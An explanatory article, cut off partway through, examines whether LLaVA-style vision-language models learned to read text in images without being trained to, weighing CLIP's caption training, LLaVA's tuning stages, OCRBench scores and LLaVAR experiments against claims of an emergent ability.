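# Do large vision-language models read text without being trained to? Emergent zero-shot abilities and how they are tested

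## How LLaVA-style models work and what the claim means

A large vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and answers in text. LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) is an early openly released example. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*) built it by joining an existing image encoder to an existing language model, then tuning the combination on about 158,000 machine-written conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about everyday photographs. The finished model could read text in pictures, such as the words of a meme it had to explain, an ability called optical character recognition (OCR). Liu and colleagues called this ability "impressive" and wrote that it is "rarely covered in our training data".

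In that remark, "our training data" means the data from the two training stages that LLaVA's developers ran themselves. It excludes the much larger collection of images and captions used to train the image encoder before they adopted it. The explanation of how a model can read a sign when almost nothing in its tuning paired a sign with its words depends on this distinction.

### CLIP, the image encoder

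The encoder comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a system from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. The text in each pair already accompanied the image and was not a label written for the dataset.

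CLIP has two networks, which train together. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (N was 32,768) and computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption, N × N values in all. Write S(i, j) for the similarity of image i and caption j, and s for a scaling factor that training also adjusts. The loss for image i is then

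−log [ exp(s·S(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s·S(i, j)) ],

which is small when the image's own caption scores well above the other 32,767. A matching term asks each caption to pick out its image, and the total averages the two. Training thus pushes up the similarity of the N true pairs and pushes down that of the N² − N false ones.

Radford and colleagues had first tried a more demanding task, training a network to predict the caption word by word. It learned to recognise the object classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicts which words occur in the caption regardless of order. Replacing prediction with matching made that baseline another four times as efficient. The matching loss does not reward spelling a word out. But if the caption of a shop-front photograph gives the shop's name and no other caption in the batch does, any encoder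 feature that responds to the painted name will lower the loss. Much of the dispute about LLaVA depends on how often web captions offer such a clue, which is an empirical question.

After training, CLIP can classify pictures without further examples. The user supplies a list of candidate labels and puts each into a phrase such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder turns the phrases into vectors, and CLIP picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's. A softmax over the scaled similarities, the same expression as in the loss, gives each label a probability. The procedure also works for text. Radford and colleagues list OCR among the tasks CLIP learns in training, and they got better results on text datasets by putting the candidate string in quotation marks. However, CLIP can only choose a string from the list it is given, whereas LLaVA has to generate its answer piece by piece.

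### LLaVA's parts and its two training stages

LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder. The version it uses, ViT-L/14, is a transformer that divides the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, so an image 224 pixels wide and high gives 256 squares (16 × 16). LLaVA takes a grid of vectors from the end of the network, one for each square, instead of CLIP's single summary vector. Liu and colleagues found that the grid from before the last layer did slightly better on a set of school science questions than the grid from after it (90.92% against 89.96%). They suppose that the last layer focuses more on global properties of the image and that the layer before it keeps more local detail. Small print is local detail in this sense, since a word 42 pixels wide spans only three squares.

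Next comes the projector, which in the original LLaVA is a single matrix:

H = W·Z.

Here Z is the grid of image vectors, W is the matrix, and H is the resulting sequence of vectors, each the same length as the vectors the language model uses to represent words. The same W multiplies each image vector separately, so it can re-express what that vector contains but cannot combine neighbouring squares or join strokes into a letter. Any information about letters in H must therefore already be in Z.

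The last part is Vicuna, a chatbot that its developers made by tuning the open language model LLaMA on text conversations. Vicuna receives the image vectors and the words of the user's request as one sequence and generates an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The probability of an answer of L tokens is a product,

p(answer | image, request) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | image, request, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

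and training raises this probability for the answers in the data. Every factor depends on the image and also on the words that came before. So a correct word in the output can have two origins. The pixels may have determined it, or the language model's expectation of which words are likely, its language prior, may have supplied it. The output alone does not show which.

Stage 1 trains only the matrix W. It uses captioned web images from the CC3M collection, which Liu and colleagues cut down to 595,000 pairs. To cover a wide range of concepts with few images, they skipped noun phrases that occurred fewer than three times in the captions, then added captions for each remaining phrase, starting with the rarest and taking at most 100 for any common phrase. The procedure did not select for or against pictures with writing in them. Each pair became a one-turn exchange in which an instruction such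 as "Provide a brief description of the given image." is the request and the original caption is the answer. One pass over the data took under four hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

Stage 2 trains the language model too, using 158,000 samples written by a text-only version of GPT-4. The photographs come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with human-written captions and labelled boxes around the objects. GPT-4 received the captions and box coordinates but not the photographs, and was told to write as though it were looking at the image. It produced 58,000 conversation samples, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning exercises. The prompt for the conversations listed object types, counts, actions, locations and relative positions as topics for questions, but not writing in the images.

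GPT-4 could therefore include the words on a sign only if a caption quoted them or the object implied them, as a stop sign does. At least one caption does seem to have quoted a sign. In one of the worked examples that Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 as a pattern, the captions describe a fire hydrant in the snow. One mentions a movie theater with its show times above the doors, and another reads "A hotel for dogs in the snow in winter." *Hotel for Dogs* is a 2009 film, so the annotator probably copied the title from the front of the theater. The example's conversation covers the hydrant and the weather but leaves out the theater. It therefore seems fair to say that such data "rarely covered" text, but not that it never did.

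Stage 2 ran for three passes over the samples and took under ten hours. GPT-4 then judged the model's answers to 90 questions about 30 COCO photographs. LLaVA scored 85.1% as high as a text-only GPT-4 that was given the true captions and bounding boxes, but only 21.5% without stage 2. These questions test description and reasoning rather than reading, but the results show that a model can barely answer questions after stage 1 alone, regardless of what its image vectors contain.

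| Part of LLaVA | What shaped it beforehand | Stage 1: 595,000 web captions | Stage 2: 158,000 GPT-4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder (CLIP ViT-L/14) | 400 million web image–text pairs | frozen | frozen |
| Projector (W) | nothing; it is new | trains | trains |
| Language model (Vicuna) | text only | frozen | trains |

Because the encoder stays frozen throughout, LLaVA's own training cannot add a visual distinction that CLIP does not already make. If two printed words produced the same grid of vectors, no change to W or Vicuna would let LLaVA distinguish them. Stage 2 can train the language model to use differences between vectors that it would otherwise ignore, and to answer when someone asks what a sign says. But any letter information LLaVA uses must come from CLIP. When it answers correctly without such information, it must be relying on the language prior and the rest of the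 scene.

### What counts as OCR

"Reads text" covers several tasks of very different difficulty. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines OCR strictly, as faithful transcription. The output should reproduce all the visible text, notation and document structure in a stated part of the image, and should contain nothing that cannot be checked against the image. Under this definition, answering a question about a sign is a downstream task, not OCR, and a model may answer correctly after reading only half the sign.

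Researchers who test vision-language models usually draw the line more widely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *OCRBench*, a group under Yuliang Liu (LLaVA's first author is Haotian Liu), examined 14 models on five kinds of task. Three of them recur in the debate about LLaVA:

- Cropped-word recognition. The model gets a small image that contains a word or a line and has to say what is written. Somebody else has already found the text.
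- Questions about text in a scene. The model gets a whole photograph and a question whose answer is written somewhere in it, so it must find the right text as well as recognise it.
- Questions about documents. The image is a scanned page, a chart or an infographic, with small type and a layout that matters to the answer.

The other two are extracting named fields from receipts and forms, and transcribing handwritten formulas. The five do not include full-page transcription, the central case for Li and colleagues.

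A claim that a model in this family can read should name the task, because performance on one task doesn't reliably predict performance on another. BLIP-2, a model from the same year as LLaVA that connects a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model, recognised 79.1% of the cropped words in a dataset called IIIT5K. It answered 23.5% of the questions about text in photographs in TextVQA and 3.2% of those about documents in DocVQA. Specialised systems with full supervision reached 96.6%, 73.7% and about 90% on the same three datasets. Part of BLIP-2's drop is due to resolution, since most models in this family worked from images of 224 by 224 pixels, in which the text of a scanned page is almost illegible.

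Transcription also differs from question answering because the model has to find the next bit of text, copy it to the output and move on, perhaps hundreds of times. In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that do this in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small general-purpose model. They ranked its attention heads, the units that select which earlier positions in the sequence to draw on, by their role in transcribing images and separately by their role in copying a phrase out of a long text. The two top-20 lists shared 13 heads for running text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas. When they disabled the top 20 text-copying heads, the error in transcribing images rose from 0.11 to 0.62 on a scale where 0 is perfect.

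This overlap helps explain how a language model could read text in images at all. Once image vectors are in the same sequence as words, the mechanism that copies words can work on them too. The overlap is weaker evidence about where the ability to read comes from. General-purpose models typically train on corpora that include documents, as Li and colleagues describe, so it may reflect how training on text images changes the copying mechanism rather than what the mechanism can do without that training.

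LLaVA, a model from 2023, still serves as the test case because the data for both of its training stages is public. Developers of current general-purpose systems generally do not disclose what share of their training data consists of documents, so outsiders cannot tell what such a system was or was not taught to read. The public record for LLaVA does not cover CLIP's training data, because OpenAI released the trained networks but not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train them.

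### Zero-shot

Papers on LLaVA-style models call the models' reading "zero-shot", a term whose meaning has widened. In computer vision, it first referred to recognising classes that were absent from the training data. *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) describes a system that learned attributes such as shape and colour from some kinds of animal, then recognised other kinds from descriptions based on those attributes, with no training images of them. The dataset had over 30,000 images in 50 animal classes. A year earlier, *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio, 2008) had set the more ambitious goal of having a system attempt a new task from a specification, with few or no examples. Two of its test problems were in character recognition.

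Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" more broadly than for unseen classes. They use it to mean generalisation to unseen datasets, which they treat as a proxy for performing unseen tasks. The proxy is loose, as they concede for many standard image datasets, where a zero-shot score measures robustness to a different kind of picture more than the learning of a new task. This matters a great deal for text, because a model can be zero-shot on IIIT5K if it trained on none of that dataset's images, even if it trained on a million other pictures of words.

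Liu and colleagues describe their evaluation in *OCRBench* as zero-shot, although it includes LLaVAR, whose developers had gathered text-rich images to improve LLaVA's reading. The term is therefore informative only when a writer specifies which stage of training it covers. For the original LLaVA, it could mean three things. The weakest claim is that the model had no training examples from the test dataset. A stronger claim is that LLaVA's own two training stages contained no examples of reading. Its developers come close to this claim, but they say "rarely" rather than never. The strongest claim is that no stage contained any such examples, including CLIP's training, and nothing in the LLaVA paper supports that.

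### Emergent

"Emergent" has two senses that are easily confused. The first concerns scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Researchers test for this by plotting performance against model size or training computation. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition and subtraction, for example, stays near zero over several orders of magnitude of computation and then climbs steeply at 13 billion parameters. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or come from the choice of metric, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

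In the sense that matters for LLaVA, an ability is emergent if no stage of training was meant to teach it. Liu and colleagues used the word this way when they described an "emergent behavior" in which LLaVA understands visual content that its training did not cover. They did not plot reading ability against model size. Their comparison of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter one used science questions, and the two scores differed by about one point.

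Neither sense implies the other. A small model might read without having been taught to, and an ability that developers train for deliberately might still appear only above a certain size. The two senses overlap in one respect, since Wei and colleagues observe that the tasks in their survey were not explicitly part of pre-training either. The untrained sense is also hard to apply because it depends on what developers "set out to teach". OpenAI did not assemble 400 million captions to teach reading, but if many of those captions repeat words visible in their images, the data still contain training signal for reading, which is known as incidental supervision. An ability learned from such data is emergent in the sense that the developers did not aim for it, even though it is an ordinary result of training on that data.

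### Three accounts of the result

In *OCRBench*, Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations of why these models can read, and also report that the models rely heavily on guessing. Together with doubts about the tests themselves, this leaves three accounts to weigh against the evidence.

One interpretation of the claim is that the ability to read arose from joining two general models. In this view, CLIP's encoder represents the shapes of letters as it does other shapes, the language model contributes spelling and vocabulary, and the projector connects them. The combined model can then read text in images, although no stage of training was designed to teach it to.

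Another possible explanation is that CLIP had already learned to read from web captions. Many of its training images came with captions that repeat the words visible in them, so matching images to captions partly required learning to read. On this account, LLaVA's two training stages only enabled the language model to put what CLIP recognized into sentences.

The last possibility is that the scores overstate how well the models read, because the models guess likely words from context and a few visible shapes, some test images or answers were in the training data, and lenient scoring marks a long answer correct if the right string appears anywhere in it.

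## The case that text recognition appeared without being trained

The first evidence that LLaVA could read was a few example conversations. In one, Liu and colleagues gave it a meme from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which chicken nuggets form a rough map of the world under a 20-word sentence about the beauty of the Earth from space. When they asked LLaVA to explain the meme, its answer included the sentence word for word. The answer also included a punchline that it said was printed in smaller letters at the bottom, but that text is not in the picture. In another example, they gave LLaVA a hand-drawn sketch of a joke website, and it wrote code for a page that worked after one small correction.

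### From "rarely" to "never explicitly"

LLaVA's developers wrote that their training data "rarely covered" OCR. Two other papers use stronger wording. *Large Multimodal Models* (Li, 2023), a set of tutorial notes, lists LLaVA's reading as "an emerging property" and adds that LLaVA has "never been explicitly trained on OCR data". *On the Hidden Mystery of OCR in Large Multimodal Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the study that became OCRBench, calls LLaVA's zero-shot OCR excellent and says it came "without explicitly training on the OCR domain-specific data". Chunyuan Li, who wrote the tutorial notes, is an author of all three papers, so the stronger wording comes from papers by one of LLaVA's own developers.

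"Rarely" implies that the data contained some examples of reading. "Never explicitly" sounds stricter, but it allows any number of examples as long as nobody collected them for that purpose. Without "explicitly", the claim becomes one that no one has shown to be true.

Li defines OCR data as images that contain text from their own captions. This definition applies regardless of why the images were collected. By that standard, "never" looks doubtful even for LLaVA's own training, since stage 1 used 595,000 captioned web images that nobody had screened for writing. Li's sentence leaves out CLIP's training data, but the definition would also cover any such pairs there. When discussing LLaVA's recognition of Elon Musk, its developers note that CLIP may have been trained on pictures of him, but they do not raise the same possibility for text.

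The tutorial notes add three examples. LLaVA's response to the logo of a conference in Vancouver included the word "Vancouver" but also mentioned a possible laptop in the picture. Its response to the logo of a workshop called "Computer Vision in the Wild" included the full name. The last picture contained the handwritten word "LLaVA". The response gave the word as "Llava" and described it as possibly an abbreviation for a location.

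Of these examples, the handwritten name is the strongest evidence that LLaVA reads text. Vicuna's developers finished their chatbot before LLaVA existed, so a language model predicting probable words is unlikely to have produced the name. The odd guess about a location also suggests that the model could not identify what the name referred to. However, the name has only five letters, and one of LLaVA's developers chose it.

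### How joining two models could produce a reader

Yuliang Liu and colleagues propose a way that reading could arise from parts that do other jobs. The argument for an untrained ability requires such a mechanism, but it doesn't require showing that the models were never trained to read.

A language model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token it receives, and all its later processing starts from these vectors. Stage 1 trains only the projector, so it can make the right caption more probable only by mapping images to vectors the language model can already use. LLaVA's developers describe the stage as training "a compatible visual tokenizer" for the frozen model. According to Yuliang Liu and colleagues, the image vectors come to resemble the embeddings of the corresponding words. This helps the language model recognise text, which it can then report in sentences.

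An illustration shows how much this could achieve. Suppose CLIP gives the painted word "coffee" a vector z₁ close to z₂, its vector for a cup of coffee. Since the projector is a matrix, W·z₁ and W·z₂ will also be close:

‖W·z₁ − W·z₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖z₁ − z₂‖,

where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. If stage 1 has taught W to send cups of coffee to a place where the language model responds with "coffee", the painted word will land near it too. The language model knows how to spell "coffee", so it will write the word correctly. LLaVA could do this even if neither of its training stages included a single picture of a word.

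This is a good argument, and it explains why a model might read shop signs after training on photographs of shops. A mechanism that passes on meaning should work well for common words that name visible things, and badly for telephone numbers or strings of random letters, which don't name anything visible.

The weak point is the supposition about CLIP. Nothing would lead an encoder that had learned only about shapes to represent the painted name of a hot drink similarly to the drink itself. Something in CLIP's training must have connected them, most likely the captions. Yuliang Liu and colleagues, who state the alignment explanation most clearly, mention OCR-like data in the training of CLIP-style encoders before they mention alignment. They consider the question hard to settle and suggest an experiment that varies the amount of multimodal training data and measures the effect on OCR.

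### The 2023 evaluation

The first version of the study by Yuliang Liu and colleagues measured how often models read text correctly, which example conversations cannot show. It tested five models, one of them in two variants, on what they count as 24 datasets. Fourteen contain cropped words, including curved, partly hidden and artistic lettering, English handwriting (IAM) and Chinese shop signs (ReCTS). Six contain questions about text in photographs, book covers and documents. Three test whether models can find particular fields in forms, receipts and nutrition labels, and the last contains handwritten formulas.

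They gave every model the same prompts. For cropped words they asked "what is written in the image?", and for photographs and documents they used the dataset's own questions. For receipts they used four fixed questions, such as when the company had issued the invoice. For formulas they asked for LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use for typesetting. An earlier custom was to request the answer in quotation marks and score only the quoted text, but this penalises a model that reads the word correctly and omits the marks. The group therefore accepted any answer that contained the correct string. They also shrank each image until its longer side was 224 pixels.

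The following table gives part of the results, as percentages. The last row contains the specialised systems that the group used for comparison.

| Model | Average, 14 word datasets | Artistic words (WordArt) | Handwritten words (IAM) | Questions about photographs (TextVQA) | Questions about documents (DocVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (FlanT5-XXL) | 63.7 | 73.8 | 40.5 | 32.2 | 4.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 61.8 | 72.7 | 42.5 | 40.3 | 6.9 |
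| OpenFlamingo | 56.7 | 60.6 | 45.5 | 29.1 | 5.1 |
| LLaVA | 53.3 | 62.6 | 50.4 | 28.9 | 4.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 40.1 | 51.4 | 28.9 | 18.7 | 3.0 |
| Specialised systems | 84.8 | 72.5 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 90.2 |

LLaVA scored 53% on cropped words, which is remarkable for a model that nobody taught to read. It also did better than all the other general models on handwriting, although most of them had trained on far more images. On artistic lettering, BLIP-2 and mPLUG-Owl beat PARSeq, a specialised system. But PARSeq had trained only on computer-generated pictures of words, so artistic lettering was unfamiliar to it too, and the group scored it by a stricter rule than the general models.

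Yuliang Liu and colleagues compare LLaVA with MiniGPT-4, a similar model that appeared at about the same time. LLaVA scored higher on 21 of the 24 datasets, although its developers used only about 750,000 training samples, compared with more than five million for MiniGPT-4. If the ability to read came from the number of captioned images in a model's own training, MiniGPT-4 should have scored higher.

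The comparison is weaker than LLaVA's 21 wins suggest, because three of them are on datasets where both models failed almost completely. LLaVA answered eight of 5,000 Chinese questions correctly (0.16%), and the other model answered five (0.10%). The counts were three against one on receipts and two against none on formulas. Excluding these three datasets, LLaVA has 18 wins, a tie at zero on Chinese signs, and two narrow losses.

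A more serious problem is that MiniGPT-4 uses BLIP-2's image encoder and the trained module that passes image information to the language model. BLIP-2 averages 63.7% on cropped words, while MiniGPT-4 averages only 40.1%. The two models get much the same visual information, so most of the 24-point gap probably comes from the language model or the form of the answers. MiniGPT-4 therefore seems to have used much less information than its encoder provided, and LLaVA's higher score is weak evidence about where its ability came from.

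Among the other models, those with more training data read better. BLIP-2 was trained on 129 million image-text pairs and mPLUG-Owl on over a billion, and these two models have the highest scores in the table for cropped words. Yuliang Liu and colleagues also note this pattern. It is at least as consistent with models learning to read from captions as with reading ability coming from joining two good models.

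No model recognised a single Chinese sign correctly, and none got more than 0.2% of the formulas right. The group suggests that handwritten formulas may be too scarce in image-text pairs, which would mean that a model reads the kinds of text it has seen. If general knowledge of shapes were enough, we would expect models to do worse on formulas than on printed words, but not necessarily to fail almost completely. The low resolution and the unfamiliar output format may account for part of the drop.

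The same division appears among newer models in the later version, OCRBench. InstructBLIP and BLIVA both scored 73.7% on artistic words, again slightly above the specialised system's 72.5%. The models did poorly on handwriting, Chinese, strings of digits and documents. LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, the successor to the original LLaVA, scored 0 on the Chinese signs and 8.5% on DocVQA. The alignment mechanism would produce roughly this pattern, because it favours words with familiar meanings, but so would guessing from context. The group's test with shuffled letters addresses that possibility.

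### Which models had training in reading

A model's training data determines whether its scores can count as evidence for or against the claim, and the models in the two versions of the study differ widely in what they were trained on.

| Model | Captioned images in its own training | Tuning data meant to teach reading | Use as evidence for an untrained ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 595,000 web images | none | best available, but leaves CLIP's training open |
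| MiniGPT-4 | 5 million, plus BLIP-2's | none | limited by the large caption data |
| OpenFlamingo | 15 million samples from web collections | none | limited by the large caption data |
| BLIP-2 | 129 million | none | limited by the large caption data |
| mPLUG-Owl | over 1 billion; the encoder trains too | none | weak |
| LLaVAR | 1 million, of which 422,000 chosen for their text | yes | none, but useful beside LLaVA |
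| InstructBLIP | inherits BLIP-2's | yes, OCR-VQA | none |
| BLIVA | builds on InstructBLIP | yes, OCR-VQA | none |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 558,000 web images | yes, OCR-VQA | none |

OCR-VQA, which appears in three of these rows, is a set of more than a million questions about book covers, such as who wrote the book. Training on it directly teaches a model to read titles and names. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) leave InstructBLIP out of their comparisons in *LLaVAR* for this reason. LLaVA-1.5 was also trained on OCR-VQA, which matters more because its name could easily lead readers to take its OCRBench scores as evidence for the claim about the original LLaVA. The original LLaVA appears only in the first version of the OCRBench study.

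Given the audit, the InstructBLIP and BLIVA results on artistic words cannot support the claim, since both models were trained to read text. But BLIP-2 reached the same score, 73.8%, without that tuning, so training on book covers brought no visible improvement on this dataset. BLIP-2's ability to read artistic lettering came from its encoder or its 129 million captions.

The largest captioned collections in the table come from LAION, a public set of web images paired with the text that accompanied them. Zhang and colleagues write that many LAION captions are "equivalent to incomplete OCR results", since the words in an online image sometimes appear in its caption. If they are right, BLIP-2 and mPLUG-Owl received a lot of unplanned training in reading. The original LLaVA is the only model in the study whose own training was both small and free of LAION captions. The evidence for untrained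 reading therefore depends on LLaVA's row alone in each table, and on what CLIP had learned before LLaVA's developers used it.

### What LLaVAR's text data changed

If LLaVA had already gained the ability to read text from its components, training it to read should not improve it much. Zhang and colleagues gave it this training and kept nearly everything else the same.

LLaVAR started from LAION images and used a trained classifier to find those that contained text. It sorted a sample into 100 clusters and kept 14 after inspection, including posters, book covers, advertisements and logos. This gave 422,000 images. An ordinary OCR program transcribed each one, and the transcript became the correct answer to a request such as "Identify any text visible in the provided image." Stage 1 trained on these pairs together with LLaVA's captions. For stage 2, the text-only GPT-4 wrote conversations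 about another 16,000 images, working from two OCR transcripts and a caption for each. The caption came from a copy of the image with the text painted out, so that it would describe the rest of the picture.

The next table compares LLaVAR with Zhang and colleagues' retrained version of LLaVA at two image sizes. Scores are percentages. CT80 is a set of curved words, and ST-VQA contains questions about text in photographs.

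| Dataset | LLaVA, 224 pixels | LLaVAR, 224 pixels | LLaVA, 336 pixels | LLaVAR, 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT80 | 61.5 | 81.6 | 64.9 | 83.0 |
| ST-VQA | 24.3 | 30.2 | 28.9 | 39.2 |
| TextVQA | 31.0 | 39.5 | 36.7 | 48.5 |
| OCR-VQA | 10.8 | 23.4 | 11.0 | 23.8 |
| DocVQA | 5.2 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 11.6 |

These are large gains. Because CLIP's encoder stayed frozen, it gives LLaVA and LLaVAR exactly the same vectors for the same picture. CLIP's vectors must therefore have contained information about letters that LLaVA was not using, and the added data taught the projector and language model to use it. This supports part of the case for an untrained ability, because the information was already in an encoder that LLaVA's training had not taught to read. It also weakens the case, because connecting the two models without training them to read gave access to only some of that information.

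In one variant of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the OCR transcripts in stage 1 with the images' ordinary web captions and left out the 16,000 conversations. On TextVQA at 336 pixels, plain LLaVA scored 36.7%. Adding the transcripts in stage 1 raised this to 46.5%, and adding the captions instead raised it to 45.6%. The captions thus produced about nine-tenths of the transcripts' gain, although nobody had written them to teach reading. On OCR-VQA, the captions did slightly better than the transcripts (27.0% against 26.1%).

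In this experiment, incidental supervision worked almost as well as deliberate supervision, and the stage that changed trained only a single matrix. This makes it hard to argue that a model had no training in OCR just because it had no OCR task. However, Zhang and colleagues scored answers by whether they contained the correct string, and they warn that this may favour variants with longer outputs.

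They also tried their stage 2 data on mPLUG-Owl, whose developers had used over a billion image-text pairs. The extra conversations made little difference, raising TextVQA from 40.3% to 40.8% and CT80 from 81.9% to 84.7%. At the same image size, LLaVAR scores 39.5% and 81.6%, so fewer than half a million examples chosen for their text gave it nearly the same scores as mPLUG-Owl had from a billion general web pairs. The models differ in other ways, but such close scores would be hard to explain if web captions taught nothing about reading.

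Scores on short words overstate how well the original LLaVA could read without being trained to. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,673 OCR-VQA questions whose answers had more than ten characters. At a resolution of 224 pixels, LLaVA produced the exact answer 1.6% of the time, and another 8.7% of its outputs contained a string at least 50% similar to the answer. LLaVAR, a version trained to read text, reached 6.8% and 22.8%, which is still far from reliable.

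Small type explains only some of this. In another test, Zhang and colleagues took 825 questions about book covers whose answers an OCR program could detect, and rescaled the images so that the letters of the answer were between 3 and 19 pixels high. LLaVAR's accuracy fell sharply below 7 pixels, while LLaVA did badly at every size.

Larger images helped LLaVA only up to a point. Its scores rose on all five datasets when the image size increased from 224 to 336 pixels. Zhang and colleagues then built a version for 896-pixel images, in which 16 copies of CLIP's encoder each processed one part of the picture. It scored only 30.5% on TextVQA when trained on LLaVA's original data, and reached 52.1% only when the data about text was added. This version had a smaller language model, and its new layers may have needed more examples than LLaVA's data provided, so we can't conclude from the low score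 that the extra detail was useless by itself.

LLaVA seems to have read part of the title on a poster for *A Man Called Otto*, starring Tom Hanks, and invented the rest. Over several questions, it called the film "The Call of the Ottoman", with Daniel Craig, and then "A Man Called Ove", the title of the Swedish film that the American one remakes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the language model filling in from its own knowledge while the encoder supplied nothing helpful. That seems too harsh, because "Ottoman" contains "Otto", and a model that had detected no letters would be very unlikely to name the right film's Swedish original. LLaVAR named Tom Hanks correctly and gave the release date, but it misspelled the hero's name as "Ottol".

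### Why newer models cannot test the claim

LLaVA's developers suggested in their first paper that pre-training on more image-text data would improve its coverage of OCR, so they evidently thought the assembled model lacked some of the reading ability it needed. Their next model's tuning data included questions about book covers, and training models to read soon became a normal part of building such systems.

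Scores rose quickly on OCRBench, a test of 1,000 questions worth one point each. In the 2024 results that Yuliang Liu and colleagues collected, the second version of OpenFlamingo scored 149, LLaVA-NeXT with a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna scored 532, and MiniCPM-V 2.6 had the highest score, 852. Size was not the main reason, since InternVL2-1B, with about one billion parameters, scored 755, while IDEFICS-80B-Instruct, with 80 billion, scored 283. That gap is hard to explain if reading simply emerges as models grow. Differences in training data and image resolution are a more likely explanation.

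General-purpose models now typically train on documents, so a current model that transcribes a page without error provides no evidence about whether reading can appear without training. All three accounts of LLaVA's result predict that a model trained to read will be able to.

The original LLaVA reads text much less accurately, but researchers can count how many of the 753,000 samples from its two training stages have answers that repeat words from the picture. If they found almost none, the claim about LLaVA's own training would hold. Explaining the letter information that LLaVAR extracted from the frozen encoder would still require examining the captions that CLIP learned from.

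## The case that web captions had already taught it

### What the frozen encoder settles

Because Liu and colleagues never changed CLIP's image encoder, any letter information that LLaVA uses was already in CLIP's output. This alone doesn't show that CLIP's training taught it anything about letters. A square of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours holds 588 numbers, and CLIP's ViT-L/14 turns each square into a vector of 1,024, so even a network with random weights could pass on much of what the pixels contain, letters included. But LLaVA needed letter information in a form that one matrix and a language model could use after very few examples of reading. That form must have come from CLIP's training. Radford and colleagues trained the encoder from scratch, and its only task was to match pictures with captions.

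Captions could have taught CLIP to read in two ways. Many of them may have repeated the words in their pictures, so reading those words helped CLIP match pictures to captions. That would be incidental supervision. Alternatively, captions about other things may have taught CLIP to represent shapes so well that it could also recognize letters. Reading would then be a real case of an untrained ability, though it would have arisen in CLIP, before LLaVA's developers connected it to a language model. The frozen encoder is compatible with both explanations.

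### How well CLIP reads

Early in CLIP's development, Radford and colleagues noticed "primitive OCR capabilities" that seemed to improve steadily as the project went on. They later measured the ability on several datasets, and the table gives percentages for four of them.

| Dataset | Content | CLIP, zero-shot | Linear classifier on CLIP's features | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
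| MNIST | single handwritten digits | 88.4 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| SVHN | house numbers in street photographs | 51.0 | – | 96.4 |
| IIIT5K | cropped words from photographs | 90.0 | – | 98.9 |
| SST-2 | film-review sentences turned into images; positive or negative? | 67.9 | 80.5 | 97.5 |

LLaVA's version of the encoder did slightly worse, scoring 87.2% on MNIST and 64.0% on the film reviews, the two datasets for which Radford and colleagues give comparable scores.

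CLIP picks each answer from a list, so these scores don't measure transcription. The list for each IIIT5K image has 1,000 words, so picking the right one takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). Writing down five random letters without a list takes 23.5 bits (5 × log₂ 26). An encoder that registers a word's length and a few of its letters could do well at picking from a list and still be unable to transcribe the word. Still, random choice would score 0.1% on IIIT5K, and CLIP scored about as well as a 2014 system built for reading words, which scored 89.6%.

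The film reviews show that CLIP had learned more than what words look like. A linear classifier on its features judged the sentiment of sentences shown as images with 80.5% accuracy, about the same as the 80.0% of a simple text model that averages word vectors. Radford and colleagues fitted the same kind of classifier to 56 other image models, and the best reached 59.0%, where chance is 50%. Many of those models were trained without captions, which suggests that captions mattered, though the models also differ in other ways.

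On MNIST, CLIP did worse than a classifier that works on raw pixels (92.5%). Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for similar pictures and found almost none, but they write that digitally rendered text is common in that data. This remark is the most direct evidence about what CLIP had seen, though it covers only the pictures and not how often the captions repeated the text.

Training a linear classifier on labelled digits raised CLIP's MNIST score to 99.2%, so CLIP's features already separated the ten shapes almost perfectly. Those features extended to a kind of writing that CLIP had hardly seen, as the account based on joining two general models would predict. But CLIP partly lacked the connection between each shape and its name, which was harder to make without examples that paired the shapes with words.

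### How often captions repeat the words in a picture

Researchers can't inspect CLIP's captions, but they can inspect those in LAION-2B, about two billion of LAION's image-text pairs, which other developers used to train OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a program for finding and recognising text on all of the images. They then split the recognised text and the caption into two sets of words and calculated

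rate = |caption words ∩ words in the picture| / |caption words|.

A caption with a rate above zero is a parrot caption. For example, one product photograph is captioned "Flute is my super power Tote Bag". The first five of these seven words appear on the bag, so the rate is 5/7, or 71%.

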